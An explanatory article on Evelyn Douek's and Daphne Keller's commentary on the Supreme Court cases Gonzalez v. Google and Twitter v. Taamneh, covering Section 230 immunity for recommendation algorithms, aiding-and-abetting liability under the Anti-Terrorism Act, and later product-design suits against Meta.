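# Evelyn Douek on Gonzalez v. Google, Twitter v. Taamneh and Section 230

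## What were the two cases about, and where does Douek discuss them?

*Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh* were lawsuits over terrorist attacks by the Islamic State (ISIS), and the US Supreme Court heard them on consecutive days in February 2023. In each, relatives of a victim argued that internet companies shared the blame, because ISIS had used their services to spread propaganda and find recruits. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies the rules that companies and governments set for online speech, followed both cases on her podcast, Moderated Content. She usually discussed them with Daphne Keller, who directs the Program on Platform Regulation at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. Keller is a former associate general counsel at Google, and she and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Google in *Gonzalez*.

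### The two statutes

Section 230 is a 1996 US statute. Its central sentence, subsection (c)(1), reads: "No provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..."

"Interactive computer service" includes websites, social networks, search engines and companies that sell internet access. The word "user" extends the protection to a person who shares someone else's post.

"Treated as the publisher or speaker" describes the lawsuits that the statute blocks. The victim of a reader's libelous letter can sue both the reader and the newspaper that printed it, but only the reader if the letter was posted on a website. A claim about something other than publishing can still go ahead, and Keller gave an example in Moderated Content's October 2022 episode on the two cases. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, parents sued over a Snapchat filter that showed how fast a user was moving, after teenagers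 who were showing off their speed died in a crash. Snap had no immunity because the parents were complaining about a feature Snap had built, not anything a user had said.

The phrase "another information content provider" limits the protection to other people's material. An information content provider is anyone who creates or develops content, in whole or in part, so the protection does not cover a site that helps to develop unlawful content. Keller's example was *Roommates*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The website asked users to state preferences, on matters such as sexual orientation, that housing law forbids realtors to ask about. Much of the argument in *Gonzalez* was over where a recommendation algorithm, the software that selects and orders content for a user, falls between these examples and plain hosting.

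The statute gives no protection against federal criminal law, intellectual property claims such as copyright, or communications privacy law. States may enforce laws that are consistent with it, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex trafficking claims. The statute has no specific exception for terrorism. Keller pointed out that platforms have no immunity from prosecution under federal terrorism law, but the families in *Gonzalez* and *Taamneh* were bringing private suits for damages.

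The families sued under the Anti-Terrorism Act (ATA), which lets US nationals (or their survivors) recover three times their losses from an act of international terrorism. The civil part of the Act originally did not mention accomplices. In 2016, the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA) added claims against anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance," or who conspires with the attacker. These claims require that a group the US government has designated as a foreign terrorist organization, such as ISIS, committed, planned or authorized the attack. Nobody supposed that Google or Twitter had carried out an attack, so the families relied mainly on the 2016 additions.

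### Paris, Istanbul and the Ninth Circuit

On November 13, 2015, ISIS attackers killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student, at a Paris café. They killed 129 other people that night, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2022). Gonzalez's father sued Google, Twitter and Facebook, but by the time the case reached the Supreme Court it concerned only Google, which owns YouTube. The family said that YouTube's software had helped ISIS spread its message by matching its videos to viewers based on their viewing history. According to the Free Speech Center's *Gonzalez v. Google, Taamneh v. Twitter (9th Circuit) (2021)*, they also alleged that Google took down some ISIS videos after complaints but did nothing to stop the same people from opening new accounts, and sometimes declined to remove an account at all.

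On January 1, 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov, acting on directions from ISIS, killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. One of them was Nawras Alassaf, a Jordanian who was visiting with his wife to celebrate the New Year. Alassaf's American relatives sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They said the companies knew that ISIS used their services to recruit, raise money and frighten civilians, and had refused to take meaningful steps against it.

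The two complaints were very similar, but they presented different questions to the Supreme Court because the trial judges had dismissed them on different grounds. The judge in *Gonzalez* dismissed the case under Section 230, while the judge in *Taamneh* dismissed because the family had not plausibly described aiding and abetting, and so never reached Section 230. The Ninth Circuit ruled on both in a single opinion in 2021, as Techdirt's *Supreme Court Leaves 230 Alone For Now* notes, but each appeal still concerned the issue on which its trial judge had ruled.

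In *Gonzalez* the Ninth Circuit agreed that Section 230 barred most of the claims. It assumed for the sake of argument that Google's algorithms recommended ISIS videos, but held that they treated those videos the same as any other user upload. The remaining claims, about advertising revenue that Google had allegedly shared with ISIS, failed for other reasons. In *Taamneh*, which involved much the same allegations, the court considered liability rather than immunity and revived the suit. It noted that ISIS accounts had appeared on Twitter in 2010, on Facebook by 2012 and on YouTube by 2013, and it found it plausible, as the family alleged, that the companies had given knowing and substantial assistance.

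The Supreme Court agreed on October 3, 2022 to hear both cases. According to Lawfare, it had taken virtually no cases about internet platforms since the 1990s. The usual reason for taking a case, a disagreement among the appeals courts, was also missing. Keller explained the families' response to this problem in the October episode. Two of the Ninth Circuit judges in *Gonzalez* had said they would have denied immunity for recommendations if an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Dyroff*, had not bound them. The families argued that this amounted to a split, hidden only by the order in which the cases were decided. Keller thought this was an odd definition of a split, particularly because the full Ninth Circuit had declined to rehear the case.

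### Immunity and liability

Immunity protects a platform from being sued at all on a kind of claim. Liability is legal responsibility for a harm under another law, here the ATA. A plaintiff has to overcome immunity and establish liability, so a platform that prevails on either issue wins. Douek made the same distinction on the day of the *Gonzalez* argument, saying that *Gonzalez* was about when platforms lose their Section 230 protection and *Taamneh* was about when they become liable under the ATA.

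An invented example shows how the two cases fit together. A terrorist group uploads a recruitment film to a video site called Reelbox, and Reelbox's software lists the film under "up next" for people who have been watching war footage. Months later a member of the group bombs a train station. The American parents of a victim sue Reelbox for aiding and abetting.

Reelbox's lawyers first claim immunity. Because the group made the film, the judge has to decide whether the parents are trying to hold Reelbox responsible as the film's publisher. If they object only to the film being on the site, they are, and their case fails regardless of how much Reelbox knew or whether the bomber ever saw the film. If they object to the "up next" list, the judge faces the question in *Gonzalez*.

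If the judge decides that recommendations fall outside Section 230, the parents still have to show that Reelbox knowingly gave substantial assistance. If they can say only that Reelbox had a general idea that terrorists used its site, the judge can dismiss the suit on that ground. The suit continues only if Reelbox loses both arguments, and the next step is then gathering evidence, not a verdict. Douek raised this last point in October, when she said that, as she understood it, a ruling against the companies would send the cases back to the lower courts for findings of fact. Keller agreed.

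Immunity is useful even to a platform that would probably win on liability, because it ends the case sooner. In Moderated Content's *Tech Law SCOTUS Superbowl First Half*, which Douek and Keller recorded on the day of the *Gonzalez* argument, Keller described Section 230 as a quick route to cheaper dismissals. Douek recalled that Justice Samuel Alito had asked whether Google would collapse if YouTube were liable for posts that it knew to be defamatory. Google's lawyer had replied that Google would probably be fine, but almost every other website would not.

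Liability also matters on its own where the statute gives no immunity. Reelbox could not invoke Section 230, for example, if a federal prosecutor took the parents' place. This was one reason Douek was watching *Taamneh*, which she thought people were neglecting. A broad reading of "aiding and abetting" could expose platforms to federal criminal liability even if the Court left Section 230 unchanged.

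According to the Federalist Society's *Courthouse Steps Decision*, on May 18, 2023, the Court held unanimously that the *Taamneh* family had failed to state an aiding-and-abetting claim, and it sent *Gonzalez* back to the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of that holding.

### Douek's comments, and her doubts about the choice of cases

Douek's main comments on the cases run from the week or so after the Court took them to the week after it decided them:

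- **October 2022.** A short first reaction on Moderated Content with Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, in which Douek called *Taamneh* "a real dark horse." The full episode with Keller followed later in the month.
- **February 17, 2023.** A Stanford panel with Keller, Jack Balkin of Yale and, as moderator, Nate Persily of Stanford. It also covered the NetChoice cases, the challenges to Texas and Florida laws that restrict content moderation.
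- **February 21, 2023.** The podcast with Keller on the *Gonzalez* argument, from the same day.
- **Later that week.** Moderated Content's *Tech Law SCOTUS Superbowl Second Half*, on the *Taamneh* argument of February 22.
- **May 22, 2023.** An episode on the rulings, four days after they came out.

These sources are mostly quick, spoken reactions, and none is a scholarly article on the cases. Douek was fairly hopeful after the *Gonzalez* argument but much less so after the *Taamneh* argument a day later. On the podcast, Douek often asks the questions and Keller supplies most of the legal analysis, so a point made in an episode is not necessarily Douek's own.

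In October, Douek said she was "a little bit surprised" that the justices had picked these cases, because the causal links were "extremely attenuated." The Gonzalez family had not identified any video or feature of YouTube that led to the attack. The events were also old. Douek acknowledged that people could argue about whether YouTube had done enough since 2015, but it had become much more aggressive about removing content, and the Court would be judging a service that had since changed a great deal.

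She went further at the February panel, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Cyber Policy Center Panel Dissects Four SCOTUS Cases With Major Implications*. Nobody had alleged that the Paris attackers were radicalized through YouTube or used it to plan, or that a particular attacker had watched a recommended video. In the Istanbul case, there was no proof that the gunman ever had a Facebook or YouTube account, and the family had not identified a specific terrorist post that Twitter knew about and left up. But there was plenty of evidence that the companies had programs for dealing with terrorist content. Douek called the weak connection "potentially scary" because a company that lost on facts like these could lose on almost any.

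According to the Free Speech Center, one of the Paris café gunmen had appeared in an ISIS recruitment video on YouTube. This does not show that YouTube's recommendations recruited him or anyone else who took part, so it does not contradict Douek's point.

A better reply is that the families argued that the platforms helped ISIS grow and that ISIS then carried out the attacks. They never meant to trace the harm from a video to a gunman. The Ninth Circuit found their theory plausible in *Taamneh*, describing the companies' alleged assistance as "integral to ISIS's expansion." Douek's list of missing facts damages their case only if the law requires help with the particular attack, which was one of the questions the Supreme Court had to decide.

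Keller was as puzzled as Douek and added another reason. In a normal Section 230 case, such as one about defamation, the words themselves are unlawful. Terrorism law often depends instead on who is speaking, because the government designates certain groups, so a precedent from a terrorism case might not apply to other disputes. Douek agreed, telling Keller that "for all the reasons you say, this is a strange vehicle to choose."

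Weak causation is a flaw in the liability claim and doesn't affect how Section 230 applies to recommendations, so the Court could have interpreted the statute on these facts or on stronger ones. But judges who doubt that the underlying claim is valid have little reason to rule on an immunity from it. On the day of the *Gonzalez* argument, Douek thought the difficulty of drawing a line had scared the justices. She thought the most likely outcome was now that they would find no liability in *Taamneh* and use that to avoid the Section 230 question, and they did so three months later.

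## Does Section 230 cover a platform's recommendations?

Section 230 protects a site only for information "provided by another," and YouTube, rather than the person who uploads a video, chooses which strangers to suggest it to. The families in *Gonzalez* therefore wanted to sue over YouTube's suggestions of ISIS videos, and conceded that they could not sue over the mere presence of those videos on the site.

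### The case against immunity

*Roommates* and *Lemmon v. Snap* give this argument some support. The housing website lost its protection for questions it had asked, and Snap lost its protection for a speed filter it had built. Platforms also build their recommendation algorithms. But Snap's filter was dangerous regardless of what its users said, while an "up next" list is dangerous only if it includes dangerous videos.

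In *Force v. Facebook, Inc*, a case about Hamas's use of Facebook, Judge Katzmann (2019) developed the argument that recommending people to each other is different from publishing. He was dissenting in part from a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. He asked the reader to imagine being a published author. An acquaintance calls to say that he has read all your work, and puts you in touch with another writer. According to Courthouse News' *Facebook Not Liable for Connecting Terrorists Among Users*, the acquaintance adds "I think you'd really get along" and later follows up with more names. Katzmann wrote that you might call the acquaintance a matchmaker, but not the publisher of the other authors' work. In a passage that Bloomberg quoted, he said that Facebook's friend, group and event suggestions were "proactively creating networks of people." According to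 Proskauer's *Facebook Shielded by CDA Immunity Against Federal Claims*, the majority rejected the idea that a site stops being a publisher when it uses algorithms to match users with content.

Keller thought part of Katzmann's objection was to recommending people and groups, which doesn't easily apply to recommending videos. At the *Gonzalez* argument, the families' lawyer, Eric Schnapper, gave up the point, telling Justice Sonia Sotomayor that his case was "about content." Keller was surprised that he hadn't kept the point in reserve.

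The US government, which was not a party to the case, had a clearer theory. Its lawyer, Malcolm Stewart, explained at oral argument that a site would keep its immunity for the content of a video it recommended, but would have none for its own choices about how to organize videos (official transcript republished by Hendrix as *Gonzalez v. Google Oral Argument*, 2023). Stewart imagined a job site that steered better-paid listings to white applicants and worse-paid ones to equally qualified Black applicants. The complaint would be about how the site sorted the listings, even though employers wrote them. He would treat a platform the same way if it identified the users most receptive to ISIS and sent them more and more extreme videos.

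Stewart accepted that, under this theory, even a search engine's decision to return results for a misspelled name would fall outside Section 230. He thought this harmless, because no law forbids correcting people's spelling and judges could dismiss almost all such suits for lack of a valid claim. Justice Elena Kagan replied that a site can't present content without choosing how to present it, so he was "creating a world of lawsuits." Keller similarly objected that it was no answer to tell companies they would win later.

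### Douek's doubts

In the October 2022 episode of Moderated Content, Douek said that a well-informed observer might find it "intuitively attractive" to protect hosting but not amplification. She agreed that recommendation algorithms raised real concerns, and mentioned the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's example of a person who looks for vegetarian videos and ends up with vegan proselytizing. She also said that the evidence on whether recommendations radicalize people was still unclear. Her doubts were mostly about whether a court could act on these concerns without also affecting most of the internet.

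Douek pointed out that Facebook's news feed, a Twitter feed and YouTube's "up next" list are all recommendations, and that TikTok "is basically a recommendation algorithm." Keller extended the point to search engines, which exist to rank some pages above others, and could see no way for them to survive if the families were right. After oral argument, Douek complained that the lawyers had struggled with "really predictable" questions about how recommendations differ from search.

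One possible answer is to separate "pull" from "push." Keller explained that a user who searches Google for penguins is pulling ranked results, while YouTube is pushing when it suggests a penguin video she never asked for. Schnapper made a version of this argument in court, saying that YouTube stops acting as an "interactive computer service" when it sends people things they haven't requested. But Keller thought there was no clear distinction between the two, because a feed works as if the user had typed "Show me something I'm interested in."

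Douek then asked whether it counts as pushing or pulling when a user subscribes to a YouTube channel and gets that channel's videos. The user asked for the channel, but YouTube may still choose which of its videos to show first, and whether to put them above everything else on the home page. A judge could decide the case by treating the subscription as a request, but the next case might involve a user who had only liked one of the channel's videos, or watched six of them to the end. Douek doubted that federal judges were the best people to sort this out.

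She also thought they would be too slow. The question had taken decades to reach the Supreme Court, and the technology changes much faster than that. For example, Keller said that when she last looked, recommendations depended much more on tracking users' behavior than on understanding what was in a video, so a platform's ability to rank videos did not prove that it could spot illegal ones. If a court had based a rule on that description, the rule would have depended on ranking continuing to work that way.

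Finally, Douek worried that platforms would remove too much. Keller had said that platforms are bad at identifying unlawful content, and that they take down lawful speech as well when the law makes them responsible for unlawful content. Douek gave the example of YouTube, which had removed tens of thousands of videos of human rights abuses in Syria while trying to moderate violent or extremist material. She thought this might be a "harbinger" of what greater liability would bring. In the Moderated Content episode on the *Taamneh* argument, Keller said that the Syrian Archive had preserved such videos for future prosecutions, and that automated filters can't distinguish an ISIS recruitment video from a journalist's use of the same footage.

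The example is good evidence that large-scale removal goes wrong, but weaker evidence about liability for recommendations. YouTube made those deletions while Section 230 protected it, and Keller attributed them to pressure from governments. If platforms were liable only for recommending, YouTube could have stopped suggesting the Syrian videos but left them up, and a prosecutor could still have found them.

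Keller replied that over-removal would then move to the most valuable parts of a platform. At the Brookings panel *Gonzalez v. Google and the Fate of Section 230* (2023), held a week before the argument, she said that recommendations drive 70% of views on YouTube. A new musician or a protest movement that YouTube refuses to recommend may find almost no audience. Another panelist, the computer scientist Hany Farid, answered that moderation can also lead more people to speak on a site, because those who are harassed there tend to leave.

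Farid would instead ask what an algorithm is designed to maximize, and treat one designed to increase engagement regardless of the consequences differently from one designed to find relevant results. Keller agreed that this was a huge policy question but didn't think it changed the meaning of Section 230. She added that Facebook had used its algorithms to demote borderline content after finding that users engaged with it more. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, had long liked the idea of denying immunity for algorithmic promotion, but after reading the briefs he still could not work out who would win under what circumstances. Douek had a similar complaint.

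### The argument in court

Douek thought the justices were looking for a line and that Schnapper's "one job" was to supply it. She remembered Sotomayor asking him to assume that they wanted one. The transcript in Hendrix shows that Sotomayor said this to Stewart. But Sotomayor had earlier asked Schnapper how to draw a line between a neutral algorithm and active collusion with ISIS, and he hadn't given her one. When Kagan asked whether even a search engine could be liable for how it prioritized results, Schnapper said yes.

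Schnapper spent much of his time on thumbnails, the small pictures that a user clicks to open a video. He argued that a thumbnail was partly YouTube's own content because YouTube combined an image from the user's video with a web address that YouTube had created. When Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked about a plain screenshot, he said it would be purely third-party content. Under his theory, immunity would therefore depend on how a site produced its pictures. Stewart rejected the theory, and Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, pointed out that the complaint didn't mention thumbnails. Douek called the thumbnail discussion "bizarre." Keller noted in the same episode of Moderated Content that image searches have thumbnails too, so the theory didn't distinguish YouTube's recommendations from web search.

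Google also faced difficult questions. Kagan asked its lawyer, Blatt, about an algorithm designed to show ISIS videos to people who had expressed no interest in them. Blatt said that Section 230 would still apply, unless the company was colluding with ISIS in a way that broke federal criminal law. Douek mentioned this hypothetical along with one from Sotomayor about a dating app that refused to match people of different races.

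Keller thought recommending ISIS videos and targeting housing ads raised separate issues. An ISIS video is already harmful before an algorithm spreads it, whereas a lawful housing ad causes harm only when a platform hides it from people of a particular race. She thought a platform should have no immunity for that kind of discriminatory targeting. Google agreed, and Douek replied, "Fair enough."

Keller's distinction is easier to apply than the one between push and pull. A judge can ask whether the plaintiff would still have a complaint if the content were harmless, and in the housing case the answer is yes. But the distinction also leaves a deliberately pro-ISIS algorithm immune from private suits. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought such immunity was the opposite of what Congress had intended, because the provision's heading refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening of offensive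 material.

Jackson also asked about an ISIS video that appeared for a week in a "featured" box on YouTube's home page. Blatt was sure that Section 230 covered the home page but unsure whether it covered the word "featured," which might be an endorsement. Douek was a little surprised by the concession. Keller thought it could make a win for Google less valuable, because any plaintiff suing over recommendations could also allege endorsement.

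Douek was surprised at how skeptical Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito were of the families' arguments, and she thought nobody had given the justices a line they could adopt with confidence. In *Not, like, the nine greatest experts on the internet*, titled after Justice Kagan's description of the Court, Howe (2023) reported that the justices seemed wary of a ruling that could reshape tech companies' liability.

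### The thousandfold boost

A few days later, in Moderated Content's *MC Weekly Update 2/27*, Douek suggested her own limit on immunity, though not very seriously. She described a "fantasy" in which the Court called the rest of the subject a mess but held that a platform loses immunity for its CEO's tweets if it boosts them a thousand times more than anyone else's. She called this the Elon Musk rule. Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous year, had ordered changes to promote his own tweets after one got less attention than President Biden's.

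Suppose a feed scores each post by how likely a user is to engage with it and shows the highest-scoring posts first. For a cycling fan, a post about the Tour de France scores 0.6 and a joke by the platform's owner scores 0.002. The fan sees the cycling post first, which is an ordinary personalized suggestion. Now the company multiplies the owner's scores by 1,000. The joke scores 2 and goes to the top for the cycling fan and for people who like gardening or chess.

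The cycling post is at the top because of something about the user, and the joke is there because the company singled out a speaker. A judge could recognize that difference without knowing much about software. But a smaller multiplier, say 1.5, would be harder to classify, as would a boost for everyone who pays for a subscription or for local health departments during an epidemic. The rule also can't forbid boosts while permitting demotions, because dividing everyone else's scores by 1,000 would produce the same feed. Keller said at the Brookings panel that Congress meant to encourage platforms to moderate in ways that are not neutral, and demoting spam is one of them.

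If a court regarded the owner as speaking for the company, the owner's posts would not be information from "another" provider, and the company would have no Section 230 immunity for them, regardless of how much it boosted them.

More importantly, the rule wouldn't have helped the Gonzalez family, whose complaint was about suggestions based on viewing history, like the cycling post. Douek's joke describes an abuse that almost anyone would recognize, but it doesn't help resolve the disputed cases. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposed a test more generous to platforms. They would keep immunity for recommendations unless the algorithm materially contributed to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. Under that test, even a thousandfold boost might be immune, since it is only amplification.

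### Immunity until the platform knows

Another reading of the statute would avoid the distinction between hosting and recommending. Traditionally, a newspaper could be liable for a libel it printed, but a bookseller, as a distributor, was liable only if it knew what it was selling. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor on the Brookings panel, explained that Thomas thinks Section 230 may have removed only the publisher's kind of liability. If Thomas is right, a platform loses its immunity once it knows about unlawful content. An appeals court read the statute much more broadly in *Zeran*, a case from the 1990s, and other courts followed.

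Keller thought Jackson was moving in the same direction. In the transcript, Jackson talks mostly about Congress protecting sites from automatic liability for material they had failed to screen out. Alito asked more directly about knowledge. He imagined a restaurant owner posting a fake video of rats in a rival's kitchen, and YouTube refusing to take it down despite knowing it is false. Stewart said Section 230 would protect YouTube even then, because a distributor is a type of publisher. He also agreed with Justice Brett Kavanaugh that the question wasn't before the Court.

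Blatt replied that the more a site moderates, the easier it is to say that it knew, or should have known, about whatever it left up. Some sites would stop moderating as a result, and others would remove anything that anyone might object to. She also relied on the statute's exception for federal criminal law. Hardly any federal crimes impose liability without knowledge or intent, so the exception would have little purpose if the statute blocked only that kind of liability.

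Under a knowledge rule, judges would not have to settle the argument about subscribed channels, because the rule would treat hosted and recommended videos alike. But Douek's Syrian example would become more relevant, because anyone can try to give a platform knowledge by sending a complaint, and a company that receives one about a gruesome war video can protect itself by deleting the video. Douek observed that the narrower reading "is not the interpretation of the statute that has prevailed."

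### Suing over the design

The Court decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230. According to Jenner & Block's *A No-Decision Decision*, the decision left the lower courts' protection for recommendations in place. Another appeals court departed from that protection in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) by treating recommendations as the platform's own speech. Many plaintiffs now try to avoid the issue by suing over the design of the product. Plaintiffs taking this approach won two jury verdicts in March 2026.

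In *Considering the future of Section 230 (with Ben Sperry)*, Seufert discussed two suits against Meta with Sperry, a legal scholar who opposes them and wrote a brief in a similar case. In *KGM v. Meta*, a young woman in California said that features such as autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and algorithmic recommendations had addicted her as a minor and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta to pay 70% and Google the rest. In *New Mexico v. Meta*, a jury awarded the state $375 million under its consumer protection law because Meta had failed to protect young users from predators and misled the public about safety. Sperry said that about 1,600 plaintiffs had similar claims in California alone.

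Both judges had refused to dismiss the cases under Section 230. The California judge reasoned that a feature like infinite scroll could itself cause harm, even if the user would not have been harmed without other people's content. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, thinks this reasoning is a way around the statute. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *For Meta or Worse*, he said that nobody would complain about autoplay and infinite scroll on a site full of videos of paint drying. He also estimated that an early dismissal costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that getting through the next stage costs millions. Meta and Google planned to appeal, and more test trials were to follow.

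Masnick's example shows that the content matters, but not that the lawsuit is about the content. The lawsuit over Snap's speed filter also depended on people driving cars, but it was about the filter. A fairer test would be to imagine replacing the videos with others that are just as hard to stop watching. If the plaintiff would have lost as much sleep, her complaint is about the scrolling, and no judge has to decide whether YouTube recommended a video or she sought it out.

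The design suits avoid Douek's problem for such features, but not for recommendations, which were on the same list in *KGM*. Sperry argues that the suits are ultimately about videos that glorify self-harm or make teenagers hate their bodies. Suppose a plaintiff says that an algorithm hurt her by choosing those videos. She would lose much of her case if they were replaced with equally absorbing videos about cooking. The judge would have to separate the algorithm's choice of videos from their content, as the justices had asked Schnapper to do.

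## When does hosting terrorist content amount to aiding terrorism?

To win under the ATA, the *Taamneh* family had to show that Twitter, Google and Facebook had knowingly given substantial assistance to terrorism.

### The Halberstam test

When Congress added accomplice claims to the ATA in 2016, it pointed courts to *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., as a model. Bernard Welch, a burglar, killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in at Halberstam's house. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, kept his books and helped him sell what he stole. She wasn't there that night, but the court held her liable for the killing.

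Under *Halberstam*, the person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that injured someone. The defendant must have been generally aware of playing a role in something illegal, and must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act. To decide whether the help was substantial, a court weighs six factors: the kind of act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked for a way to simplify this analysis.

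Twitter's lawyer, Seth Waxman, accepted that the attack was a wrongful act and, for the purposes of the case, that Twitter was generally aware of its role. The lawyers still disagreed about what Twitter had to know to be liable, how much help it had to give, and to whom or what. Keller complained that Waxman kept conflating knowledge and assistance, although Justice Barrett repeatedly asked him to separate them.

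Examples from the argument, republished from the official record in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), clarify the difference between knowledge and substantial assistance. Waxman imagined a neighbor who helps a man a great deal by cutting a padlock, without knowing that the man plans to steal sheep. Edwin Kneedler, the US government's lawyer, didn't think a restaurant gave substantial assistance by serving a meal to someone it knew was a terrorist. He said that giving a terrorist ten dollars could be substantial assistance if the terrorist had asked for the money to buy a knife for an attack.

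Waxman said that to be liable, Twitter had to have aided the attack that injured the plaintiff, although it didn't need to know the target in advance. Schnapper, who represented both the *Taamneh* and *Gonzalez* families, said that helping the terrorist enterprise was enough. Justice Jackson asked about a shop that sells Osama bin Laden a satellite phone. Schnapper replied that the shop could be liable even if bin Laden never used the phone in the attack.

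### The case for liability

Schnapper's best argument was that Congress had chosen Hamilton's case as the model. He said Hamilton did her work after the burglaries and did nothing that made Welch better able to commit them. If an accomplice must help with the particular crime, Hamilton should have won. Jackson disagreed because recording and selling the loot was part of the burglary business. But a rule that made Twitter's liability depend on posts about the Istanbul attack itself was still hard to reconcile with Hamilton's liability for a killing she did nothing to bring about.

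He also argued that an attack costs little compared with running a terrorist organization, which has to pay salaries and bribes and cover travel and forged documents. A law that covered only help with the attack would miss most of the help that matters. In the Moderated Content episode on the argument, Douek acknowledged that the ATA was an exceptional statute and that Congress had meant to let people sue on a broad basis.

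To show that the companies knew they were assisting ISIS, Schnapper said that the attorney general, the director of the FBI and other senior officials had told them so. He called the companies' policies against terrorist content "window dressing" because, the family alleged, the companies never looked for ISIS posts and acted only when someone reported one. The hacker group Anonymous had taken down several thousand ISIS accounts on Twitter, which suggested that Twitter could have found them too.

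Justice Kagan asked about a platform that knows terrorists are using it to recruit and has no policy of removing anything. Waxman thought even this platform would not be liable, and Kagan called his answer "quite something." She also asked why a social network differed from a bank that gives a known terrorist the same account as everyone else. Kneedler replied that banks deal with their customers individually, while a social network is open to anyone automatically.

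But Schnapper no longer sought to hold the companies liable for leaving ISIS posts up, only for recommending them. Waxman pointed out that just four of the complaint's 545 paragraphs mentioned recommendations. The concession also weakened the evidence about Anonymous. That evidence showed that Twitter could find ISIS accounts, but not that it had promoted them.

Schnapper also struggled to say where liability would end. Justice Thomas asked whether Twitter would be an accomplice to every terrorist attack by people who used the platform, and Schnapper said the answer to the question as phrased was probably yes. He suggested that liability could lapse some time after the assistance.

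### Douek's objections

In the October 2022 episode of Moderated Content, Douek worried that courts would read the knowledge requirement too broadly. The families argued that congressional hearings and news stories should have made the platforms aware of terrorist content. But a company doesn't learn which accounts to remove by reading in the newspaper that ISIS uses its site.

Douek also said that "doing more or doing better is not a standard." A platform could always hire another moderator or remove another borderline video, and the family's theory didn't specify when it had done enough to avoid liability. Keller feared that the Court would end up deciding how hard platforms must search for illegal content. European policymakers had spent years on that question, but the Supreme Court had almost no factual record to help answer it.

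Courts do apply vague standards, as when juries decide whether a driver took reasonable care, but the ATA requires knowing assistance, not carelessness, and a defendant who loses pays triple damages. Douek's objection is therefore strong against a claim that Twitter should have removed more. It is weaker against Kagan's example of a platform that removes nothing, because a court could condemn that without deciding how much moderation is enough. When Douek raised Kagan's example, Keller thought Waxman was probably right that the ATA creates no duty to have a policy, but she found it harder to say what should happen if a platform ignored specific terrorist posts that it knew about.

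Douek and Keller were both concerned that the ruling in *Taamneh* could affect how courts read other laws. Douek mentioned states that were making it a crime to aid and abet an abortion. A broad reading of "aiding and abetting" in *Taamneh* might encourage courts to read those laws broadly too. Keller made a similar point about "knowledge," which matters in cases ranging from copyright to landlords whose tenants deal drugs.

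This was why Douek thought Twitter could "lose well." According to Stanford Law School's report on the February panel, she meant that the Court could rule that Congress had wanted a "ridiculously large form of secondary liability" only for international terrorism. A bad loss would omit that limit, and plaintiffs and prosecutors could then use the ruling under other statutes.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) made it easier to imagine a ruling limited to terrorism. The Court held that the government could prosecute people for training designated terrorist groups in peaceful activities, under a separate law against giving such groups "material support." The justices reasoned that even peaceful help frees resources for violence and lends a group legitimacy. Douek saw the decision as a sign that the Court protected speech less when foreign terrorism was involved.

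Keller said that under a terrorism exception, platforms would mostly silence people who spoke Arabic or discussed Islam, because the groups on the US list of terrorist organizations were overwhelmingly Islamist. Douek agreed and said she had meant the exception only as a way to contain the damage "in a bad world."

The damage from a ruling against Twitter would also have been hard to confine to terrorism cases. Congress had used the ordinary words "aids and abets" and pointed courts to a case about a burglar. Keller saw nothing in the terrorism context that gave those words a broader meaning than they have elsewhere, so plaintiffs in other fields could have asked for the same reading.

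### The missing speech interests

During two and a half hours of argument, the justices and lawyers compared Twitter to banks, restaurants, phone companies and gun dealers. Douek was bewildered that nobody pointed out the obvious difference, that Twitter's alleged assistance consisted of carrying speech. She said the speech interest "just didn't even enter the room."

Keller explained why it should have. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. A bookseller who faces that risk will stock only the books he has inspected, and readers will lose lawful books along with obscene ones. Keller argued that too much pressure on an intermediary violates the rights of the people who write and read, and that platform users are in the same position. *Smith* doesn't settle *Taamneh*,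 since the ATA already requires knowledge. But it gives courts a reason to define knowledge narrowly, because a platform treated as knowing about everything in the news would face much the same risk as the bookseller.

Douek was most surprised when Twitter's own lawyer, Waxman, conceded without being asked that Twitter would have culpable knowledge if the Istanbul police reported ten accounts that seemed to be planning an attack and Twitter did nothing. Douek noted that Turkey was prosecuting journalists for terrorism at the time. Keller, who had handled such demands as a platform lawyer, said that Turkish officials often wanted content removed because it embarrassed politicians. The Supreme Courts of Argentina and India both worried that platforms would remove too much if any allegation counted as knowledge. For at least some claims in those countries, a platform has knowledge only after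 a court order.

Waxman's concession was narrower than it sounded on the podcast. In his original example, Twitter left the accounts up and refused to look into them. He later told Barrett that the police report would establish only knowledge. Twitter would have substantially assisted the attack only if people had used the accounts to plan it. A false report about a journalist would therefore not make Twitter liable. But Douek's objection still holds, because Twitter has to decide what to do before it knows whether a report is false, and deleting ten accounts would hurt it much less than being wrong about a massacre.

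The First Amendment came up only when Justice Kavanaugh asked whether CNN could be liable for the September 11 attacks because it had interviewed bin Laden in 1997. Al-Qaeda had later used the interview to recruit. Schnapper, the plaintiffs' lawyer, thought the claim would probably fail under *Halberstam* and added that the First Amendment would solve the problem anyway. Douek found it ironic that Schnapper was the only person to mention free speech, and that he did so to reassure the Court about broad liability.

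Keller thought his answer was especially bad for platforms. CNN would defend its own interview in court, but Twitter has little incentive to fight for a user's post, and the user may never find out that it was removed because of the ATA. Douek added that even a user who did find out could have trouble showing she was entitled to sue.

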